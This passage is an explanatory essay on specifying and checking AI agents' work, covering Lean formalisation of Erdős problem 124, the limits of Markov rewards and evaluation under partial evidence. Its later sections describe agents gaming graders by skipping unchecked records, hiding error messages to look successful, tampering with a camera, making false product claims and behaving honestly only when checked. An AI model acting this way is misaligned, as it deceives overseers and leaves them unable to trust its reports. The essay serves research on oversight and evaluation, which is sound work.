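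Two problem collections that Erdős published in 1997 omit the extra condition, and Aristotle solved that version. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom called the proof correct but compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the question on the website, and Bloom agreed that Erdős had asked that question. But Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant to ask the harder question in 1997 and miswrote it. If so, the error was in Erdős's wording and occurred before anyone used a computer.

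Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in a public collection of formal conjectures, now lists the two questions separately. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easier one and lists no solver for the harder one. This suggests that the 1996 question is still open, though the entry is undated and may not include a recent solution.

The only mismatch was in how the question had been stated. Aristotle didn't cheat and the checker made no mistake, so better code, tighter permissions, better evidence or a better scoring method would not have helped.

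### How often formal statements miss

Some mistakes in a statement are discovered because they make it impossible to prove. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No agent can prove it, so sooner or later somebody will ask why. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is harder to notice, because an agent can still prove the theorem.

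A low error rate among formal statements can become a high error rate among solved problems, because an agent is most likely to solve the statements that a mistake has made easy. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. If 2 per cent of the 353 statements had been easy by accident, that would be about seven statements. If the agent had solved all seven, most of its nine successes would have been proofs of the wrong statement. There is no sign that this happened.

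The available counts are of papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem, not of translation errors. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project found that in about 38 of 290 cases, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, so these are not failed translations. They show how often a reader would be wrong to assume that a computer has checked the main result of a paper that comes with Lean code. Subtler mismatches could add to the figure, because for many of the papers nobody had yet systematically compared the code with the text.

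Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar audit of its own site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen claims on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This is a tiny sample from one website. To measure the error rate of translation properly, experts would need to compare a large random sample of formal statements with the originals.

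The risk presumably grows with the amount of text to check. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. In Xena Project's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a classification, where leaving out a group would make the theorem false, but it would have been misleading for problem 124.

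In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

### Where else the last step is small

When verification is nearly perfect, the remaining difficulty is validation, which means deciding whether the statement is the one people wanted. This step is small in mathematics because statements are usually far shorter than their proofs and mathematicians share definitions. A mistake in a Mathlib definition is likely to surface when somebody tries to prove a familiar fact with it. Many experts can also read a famous conjecture and agree on what it means. Problem 124 had a short statement, but few people had read it carefully. Bloom had put it on the website without trying to solve it.

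The person setting the task can also write the statement themselves instead of leaving it to the agent. For another Erdős problem, number 367, Alexeev had Aristotle help with the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

Even when a computer can check every proof, people still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives AI systems 68 open problems and counts as success only a proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepts. Bloom chose these problems from 652 candidates by judging how interesting and difficult they were. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other systems scored zero.

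Some tasks outside pure mathematics are similar. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A sorting program also has a short specification, though people can get it wrong. If they require only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, so they must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Con-leche is a more ambitious example, a complicated program whose most important requirement fits in one sentence.

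The requirement for the company's nightly program can be stated about as briefly as the Riemann hypothesis: "For every possible input, the new program writes the same tables as the old one." Requiring a proof would catch the agent that drops late payments, because the proof would have to cover every night, not just the ten in the test. But the definitions behind that sentence would have to describe the database, the programming language and the whole of the old program. No library like Mathlib has definitions for one company's accounts, and perhaps three people could tell whether the description was right. The proof also would not show that the new program was faster.

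## What a numerical reward can and cannot express

A proof can show whether the nightly program still writes the same tables, but speed is a matter of degree. If the company wants to train an agent to improve the program, someone has to express the whole goal as a numerical reward. Some goals can't be expressed this way, at least with the kind of reward that reinforcement learning normally uses.

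In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each step. It learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that maximises the expected total reward. Often, each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising such a total.

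### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of events) and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s:

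- Completeness: given any two options, the company prefers one or is indifferent. It can't call them incomparable.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

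These conditions are enough to turn preferences into numbers. Suppose a one-hour run has the value 1 and a four-hour run has the value 0. By continuity, a two-hour run is exactly as good as some gamble between them. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the one-hour run, the two-hour run is worth 0.7. By independence, we can replace any outcome with its equivalent gamble, so the value of an uncertain prospect is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

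This gives a value to a whole history, not a reward for each step. To split the value into steps, Bowling and colleagues add a condition called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but may not reverse it. The value u of a history is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r is the reward and γ(t) is the discount for that step. Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if rewards and discounts of this kind represent them. Bowling and colleagues also published a Lean version of the theorem, so the open question is which goals meet the conditions.

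### Two files that must match

Suppose an agent has to write two files, each in format A or format B, and all that matters is that the formats match. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for writing the first file in A or B, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards for the second. The possible totals are:

- A then A: a₁ + a₂
- B then B: b₁ + b₂
- A then B: a₁ + b₂
- B then A: b₁ + a₂

The two matching totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two mismatched ones. If both matching choices earn the highest possible total, M, then the mismatched totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the mismatched choices are optimal too. The weaker requirement that both matching totals exceed both mismatched ones also fails, because the two sums would then differ.

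*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) contains a similar example. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, not on what came before. The paper proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Another example in the paper is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The file task breaks the fifth of Bowling and colleagues' conditions because the better choice for the second file is A if the first file is in A, but B if the first file is in B.

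Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived cases. But people don't choose their goals at random, so this result is weak evidence of how often real goals are affected.

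The company could avoid the problem by giving a reward of 1 for every file in format A. Writing both files in A would then earn the maximum reward of 2, and the formats would match. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that a reward can always single out one known policy in this way, by giving +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But the reward for format A ranks two files in B below a mismatch. If a fault forces the agent to write the first file in B, it still earns more by writing the second in A. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment often won't find the best one.

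A better fix is to let the reward depend on history. If the description of the agent's situation includes the format of the first file, the company can give a reward of 1 when the second file matches it and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues show that this works for any preferences that satisfy the first four conditions, with each step's reward equal to the amount it adds to the value of the history so far. The file task requires remembering only one letter, but other goals may need a complete record, which an agent with limited memory can't keep. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. Thirty choices between two options produce more than a billion histories, too many for an agent to learn about each one separately.

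### Different rewards for the same goal

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the original and doubled rewards to two sentences that mean the same thing.

A less obvious change is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for progress so that the agent doesn't have to wait until the end for feedback. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that these additions must take. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, add

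F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This never changes which policy is best, while any other kind of addition may do so in some environment.

For example, an agent can patch the old program in one step for a reward of 5, or rewrite it in two steps for a reward of 10 at the end. With γ = 0.9, the rewrite is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is the better choice. The company then gives the half-finished rewrite a potential of 4 and everything else a potential of 0. Reaching the halfway point adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward, and finishing from there adds −4. The rewrite is still worth 3.6 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 9, and the patch is still worth 5.

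If the company gave the 3.6 reward but left out the deduction, finishing the rewrite would be worth 12.6. But an agent that repeatedly reached the halfway point and then undid its work in one step would collect about 18.9. With the deduction, each cycle is worth 3.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.

### Goals that fit a single sum badly

Strict priorities are hard to express as a numerical reward. The company might insist that no gain in speed can justify any risk of losing a payment, but with a finite penalty, any gain justifies a small enough risk. If the agent loses a million points for a lost payment and earns 100 for a faster run, it will accept any risk below one in 10,000. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Such preferences violate continuity, and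 representing them takes two numbers in a fixed order. The agent compares the probability of safety first and uses the expected reward only to break ties.

People who say "safety first" may not mean anything this strong. Two programs will rarely carry exactly the same risk, so speed would almost never affect the choice. The company would have to accept a ten-hour run to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals without any trade-off may be less common in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

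Limits on risk are hard to express for a different reason. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it. A cautious company could score the square root of the total instead, which gives 2.24 for the safe policy and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But the square root of a sum isn't the sum of the square roots, so the reward for a step has to depend on how much the agent has already earned. Adding the running total to the agent's situation fixes this, just as remembering the first format did in the example of the two files.

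Some goals concern what the agent could have done, such as "It must always be possible to restore the old program." An agent can violate this goal even if nobody tries to restore the program. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such goals.

The usual way to combine several aims is to give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose one program scores 10 for speed and 0 for readability, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, the third program's weighted total is 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. A company that wants the program whose lowest score is highest would choose the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighting.

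Some aims may not be comparable, which would violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules such aims out. A group's preferences can also violate transitivity even when each member's preferences satisfy it. Suppose finance ranks three programs X, Y, Z, the warehouse ranks them Y, Z, X, and the auditors rank them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No single reward can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), this limits rewards learned from many people's pooled judgements. A reward model that uses a coarse description of responses must give some different responses the same reward, but a more detailed description can expose a cycle that no reward fits.

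A reward can express "do enough, then stop", but only as a trade-off. If two hours is fast enough, the company doesn't want an agent to spend another day saving a further minute, yet the formula from *Accelerate Bench* rewards every minute saved. Capping the reward would remove the incentive to continue once the agent reached the cap, but wouldn't give it a reason to stop. A small penalty for each step would, and its size also determines how sure the agent must be that it has finished. If success earns a reward of 1 and each further check reduces the reward by 0.001, another check is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that hunger and other biological drives work more like minimum requirements than quantities to maximise.

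### Constraints, temporal logic and separate rewards

A *constrained* goal has one reward to maximise and others to keep within limits. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári suggests in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that real problems are often easiest to specify with several objectives. The company could ask for the cheapest program that is late on no more than 1 per cent of nights, without putting a price on lateness.

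A constraint, however, can make it necessary to act at random, which an ordinary Markov reward never does. Suppose a cheap program is late on 2 per cent of nights, which is over the limit, and an expensive one is never late. If the agent tosses a coin each night to choose between them, it will be late on only 1 per cent of nights, which is within the limit, and it will spend less than if it always ran the expensive program. This breaks independence, because the company prefers the expensive program to the cheap one but prefers a coin toss between them to the expensive one. Constraints also make training harder, because no fixed reward is sufficient. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) recasts such problems as a game in which the agent's policy plays against a changing reward.

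*Temporal logic* is a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It suits goals about order and timing, such as "keep the old program until the new one has run for a week". It can also express the file task as "always write A, or always write B". Software can track how much of the formula the agent has satisfied and add this to the agent's situation, so Abel and Ho class temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. However, there can be many possibilities to track. If an agent must convert ten files in any order, there are 1,024 possible combinations of finished files. A formula is also either true or false, so it doesn't rank a near miss above a disaster unless someone adds numbers to it.

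The company can also keep the rewards separate and give the agent a list of numbers instead of a sum. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of policies that don't act at random, some list of Markov rewards characterises it. But an agent that has to choose between a fast program and a readable one still needs someone to write a rule for combining the numbers. Training can also be harder. Shakerinava and colleagues describe optimisation under strict priorities as still challenging.

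### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language and social skill. This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. They cite AlphaZero, a program that discovered new openings in Go although it received a reward only at the end of each game, for winning or losing. They add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk.

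In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and can't represent strict priorities. Silver and colleagues had called the single reward the general problem and multiple objectives a special case. Vamplew and colleagues argued that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also argued that separate rewards make an agent easier to adjust when priorities change, and its decisions easier to explain.

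Vamplew and colleagues are right about what sums can express, but this doesn't refute a claim about which abilities can emerge from training. They also accept that a single reward may be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. The generality argument is also weaker than it looks, because a single number can represent the choices of any rule for choosing between lists of rewards that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A rule that breaks only continuity produces a strict ranking of priorities, like the one Shakerinava and colleagues describe. So it is useful to ask which condition a particular goal breaks, and whether the company wants to break it.

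Their other objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues see this as a warning, because the reward doesn't specify what the agent mustn't sacrifice for pebbles. Separate rewards would make the trade-offs visible, but they wouldn't protect anything nobody thought to list.

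### A reward that exists but nobody can compute

When no Markov reward fits a goal, tuning the numbers won't help. The developer has to add information to the agent's state or change the form of the goal. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. They also show that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so a reward that works in a test environment may not work on the live system.

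Even when a suitable reward exists, people may choose a different one. The agent that circled the lagoon in OpenAI's boat race had a bad reward, but a reward for finishing the race quickly would have been easy to write down. The company's main requirement is just as easy to express. The agent would receive a reward of 1 for every night the new program's tables match what the old program would have written. To compute that reward directly, the company would have to keep running the old program every night.

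## What the evaluator can know about success

The company won't run the old program every night just to see whether the new one still agrees with it. It has to judge the new program on less evidence than a nightly comparison would give, which limits every criterion it could write.

### Two outcomes, one score

Let x stand for everything that happens when an agent attempts a task, including effects that nobody notices. Let E(x) stand for the evidence that reaches the grader. A criterion turns this evidence into a score, so the score is g(E(x)) for some rule g. If another outcome y produces the same evidence, so that E(y) = E(x), then

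g(E(y)) = g(E(x))

because g receives the same input both times. The proof works for any g, whether the grader is a short script, a panel of experts or a brilliant AI judge. If the grader decides partly by chance, the two outcomes have the same chance of each score. An agent that maximises its score and counts its own effort as a cost will therefore take whichever outcome is cheaper.

Suppose the nightly program also writes an archive record for every cancelled order, which somebody opens only if a customer complains. The company's script compares the tables that staff use every morning and checks that the run took less than two hours. The agent could spend nine hours rewriting the program properly, or one hour writing a version that skips the archive. Both versions pass, so the agent has an incentive to skip the archive. That incentive is stronger if the company scores speed on a scale,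 using the formula from *Accelerate Bench*. A complete run of two hours scores 0.5, while a run that skips the archive and finishes in 100 minutes scores 0.58.

The agent won't necessarily skip the archive. Skipping it may not occur to the agent, or its training may have given it some reason to do the work properly. But the criterion gives it no such reason, and better grading code wouldn't help. The company has to give the grader more evidence, prevent the agent from skipping records, or rely on something about the agent other than its wish to score well.

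### Ten passes fit many rules

Philosophers of science call a related problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence doesn't settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know they didn't buy six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

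The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on beliefs about the instruments and the surroundings, so when it fails, either the hypothesis or one of those beliefs may be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but that planet didn't exist and the theory was at fault. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, claiming that people can keep any belief if they change enough others. When the company's script reports a mismatch, the fault may likewise be in the new program, the old one, or the copy of the input files.

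Passed checks raise a different problem because many theories can fit the same successes, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines by then. Similarly, ten passed nights fit both "this program is always right" and "this program is right on these ten nights and loses late payments on all the others". *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general definition for AI systems, in which two hypotheses about a system are equivalent under an evaluation if they give every possible set of results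 the same probability. They may still predict different behaviour outside the evaluation.

There are good replies to the philosophical argument that evidence underdetermines theory. Larry Laudan replied to Quine that a belief can be logically compatible with the evidence without being reasonable. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the general thesis "little more than speculation" and attributes it to a poor account of how people reason from evidence. These replies also work fairly well for software written by an engineer who is trying to preserve the results.

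That reply is much weaker when an agent has been searching for ways to pass. An explanation that is far-fetched for emeralds, which don't adapt to the people who examine them, can be quite likely for an agent. The agent may well find a program that works only on the ten test nights if that takes less work than finding the right one. The lookup-table "compiler" in *SpecBench* was more or less a grue compiler, since it worked on the test inputs and nowhere else.

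The strength of the evidence also depends on who chooses it. Suppose a program fails on one night in three. If the company picks ten nights at random, the program has a (2/3)¹⁰ chance, or about 1.7 per cent, of passing on all ten, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a program fails less often than that. If the agent picks the nights, it can choose from more than 240 good ones in a year, so ten passes are almost no evidence that the program is reliable.

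When the agent also produces the evidence, for example by writing the log that the company reads, the company's position is more like the one Descartes imagined, in which a demon caused all his experiences. But a real agent rarely controls all the evidence. The bank keeps its own records of the payments, and the company can read the new program's code. Philosophers distinguish questions that the evidence doesn't settle for now from questions that no possible evidence could settle. The question of the missing archive records is of the first kind, because anyone could open the archive and look. The obstacle is the effort this takes, and the company can decide how much effort to make.

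### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict which attempt people will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards attempts that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the people comparing attempts see only part of each one.

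In their model, the agent sees everything, but the person sees only observations, such as a log. From these, the person forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the attempt that seems better. The training procedure wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns how good an attempt looks instead of how good it is.

Let J be the true average value of a policy and J′ its average apparent value. Let O be the average amount by which people overrate its attempts, and U the average amount by which they underrate them. Then

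J′ = J + O − U

If no policy both looks best and is truly best, the one that looks best has a higher J′ but a lower J than the one that is truly best. Its O − U must therefore be higher, which requires a higher O, a lower U, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher O *deceptive inflation*, because the policy gains by making people overrate it. They call a lower U *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to stop people underrating it.

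In one of their examples, an agent installs two pieces of software and can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the second installation doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors. More scepticism doesn't always help. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and if the person is too suspicious of a missing message, the agent learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read.

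The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the training procedure has unlimited comparisons, and that people's choices follow their beliefs apart from random noise. It does not cover agents that directly tell people what happened. "Deception" here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so an agent can deceive without intending to.

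One remedy is for the training procedure to account for what people could see. Lang and colleagues show that this can work, but that it can also fail even if the procedure knows exactly what people believe. The comparisons contain enough information to recover the true values in the example with the long log, but not in the example with hidden errors, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The comparisons determine only an average value for those two outcomes, and a reward that strongly favours switching off error messages fits them perfectly. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it three times, once by luck.

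### Asking the system what it knows

The agent itself may have the missing evidence. If it wrote a program that skips the archive, its internal workings probably represent that fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows in such cases.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence stops a thief. Another lets the thief take the diamond but tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The two videos look the same, but to predict the second one, the system must somehow have worked out that the camera would show something false.

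The developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get perfect marks on these cases. A *direct translator* puts the system's own picture of the world into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool people, and the training cases include no such videos. The same-evidence result therefore also applies to the criterion for honest answers. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator even scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

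Christiano and colleagues tried several remedies. More cameras help, but the system may still search for plans that fool all of them. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then supply the correct labels, but a reporter could get those right by simulating a more careful observer. AI assistants could help people learn what the system knows, but this might take far more computing power than training the system did. Because Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method that fails in even one plausible case, these counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work, not that they would usually fail.

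*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer anyway. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and could check the classifiers against known answers, which the company can't do for a fault it doesn't know about.

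### When the evidence is there but the judgement is poor

Even a grader that sees everything can judge it badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. People can verify success on a crisp task, and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at saying whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if people systematically misjudge the results. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good evidence.

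Some criteria have a clear yes-or-no answer, such as whether the archive contains a record for every cancelled order. Others are fuzzy, such as whether the new code is readable, but the people who maintain it can probably tell. It may be hard to judge whether a new recovery procedure will cope with failures nobody has seen yet, because reviewers are likely to think of the failures they remember.

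The skipped archive is therefore a failure on a crisp task, and more evidence would fix it. On a hard-to-supervise task, more evidence or more reviewers may not help. Averaging reviewers' opinions cancels out random disagreements but leaves the errors they share. Training against their judgement can make matters worse, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be the kind reviewers miss.

### Is checking easier than doing?

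Many plans for supervising agents assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Computer scientists study a precise version of this idea, the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most expect the answer to be no. For example, anyone can quickly check whether a timetable puts two classes in the same room at the same time, but producing a timetable without clashes can take a very long search.

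When a task involves looking things up, checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as web searches, that AI models needed to do each. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks became harder.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three AI models working on very hard mathematics problems judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they got the steps right. This shows some skill at checking, but perhaps not much, because a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly as often as its steps were right.

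Checking a task can also be harder than doing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares the two jobs to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to define. If a question has many right answers, an agent needs to find only one, whereas a checker has to handle any answer the agent might give. How hard this is depends on the task, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and it is still trivial to check whether a number is odd.

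The nightly program shows why the general claim fails. It is easy to check that the program loses a payment if someone names the night, but much harder to check that it never loses one, because no single night can prove that. Checking is easy when success comes with something short or mechanical to check, such as a timetable or a formal proof, but most programs don't come with anything like that. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that their code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm.

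Writing the criterion is also a task that someone has to do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from listing in advance every answer that a grader should accept. A language model may judge answers well and still leave valid ones off the list.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better AI system can produce many more plausible scientific claims with almost no effort, while someone still has to work to check each one. Even if checking one result takes less effort than producing it, the total effort of checking can become unmanageable.

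A roughly accurate checker is useful if it is better than chance, because using it to pick the best of several attempts should raise the average quality of the result. But as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, it can't guarantee that the chosen attempt is correct. Such a checker may be good enough for a marketing brief but not for the company's accounts.

### Getting more evidence

The cheapest way to learn about things that nobody normally inspects is to inspect some of them at random. Suppose skipping the archive saves the agent 1 unit of effort. The company fully inspects 5 per cent of attempts and imposes a penalty F when it finds missing records. The agent's average gain from skipping is

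1 − 0.05F

so skipping stops paying only when F is more than 20. If the inspectors miss the problem one time in five, they catch only 4 per cent of cases and the penalty must exceed 25.

Many scoring rules don't allow such a large penalty. Suppose an agent can raise its score from 0.5 to 0.7 by skipping records, and the company can at most cut the score to 0. With 5 per cent inspection, skipping still earns 0.665 on average. The company would have to inspect about 29 per cent of attempts to remove the incentive. Inspection also has to be unpredictable, and the inspectors have to look in the right place. If a program loses one record in 10,000, a random sample of 100 records has about a 1 per cent chance of including a missing one.

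The company can also wait to see the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that could see product details its customers couldn't. Another language model simulated the customers. When the customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their ratings rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. For instance, the assistant had learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they didn't. When the customers instead rated it after learning how a simulated purchase had turned out, both the ratings and the real value rose. A study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings.

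Simulated outcomes are only as reliable as the simulation, and real ones can take a long time to appear. A yearly audit might reveal the missing archive records, but by then the program would have been losing them for months. If nobody opens the archive, waiting adds no evidence. And sometimes the first bad outcome is so harmful that the company can't risk waiting for it.

Independent replication means having someone else do the work again. The company could give the same task to a second agent and compare the two programs' output. If each agent overlooks a certain fault 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will overlook it only 1 per cent of the time. But if half of those errors come from a shared blind spot, both will overlook it about 5.3 per cent of the time, and adding more agents of the same kind won't bring the figure below 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues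 expect shared errors to be common among AI agents because they often have the same underlying model, training data and training process. Human reviewers share biases too. And if both agents test their programs on the same ten nights, the end of the month will remain untested.

AI systems can help with the checking, for example by finding the one line that matters in a log of a hundred thousand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a monitor to read everything an agent had done and report any deception it found. A separate verifier checked each report and penalised the agent if the record supported it. Their condition for success, which resembles the inspection rule, is that the expected penalty must be greater than what the agent gains by misleading the evaluator. They prove that if this condition holds,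 the verifier is perfect, and honesty can achieve the best true result, then the agent will be honest at every equilibrium. This remains true with an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the penalties remain large enough. In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives, even when the monitor was much less capable than the agent.

The monitor needs a complete record that the agent can't alter, and the company needs a way to measure how often the verifier is wrong. It can test the verifier on cases where it already knows the answer, but those may not resemble the cases it is worried about.

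Researchers have proposed *scalable oversight* for work that is too complicated for one person to judge. Its methods include splitting the work into parts that people can check, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, and that the verdicts are hard to combine when their errors are correlated. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that such methods would enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new string theory research.

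Carlsmith also considers judging the process that produced the work instead of the work itself. The company could study how an agent behaves on tasks that are easy to check and use this to predict its behavior on the others. People come to trust an accountant this way, and it can provide good evidence. But an agent that is honest only when someone can check its work will do as well on the easily checked tasks as one that is always honest. To tell them apart, the company would need to know something about how the agent works or how it was trained, or test it on tasks that it wrongly believes nobody can check.

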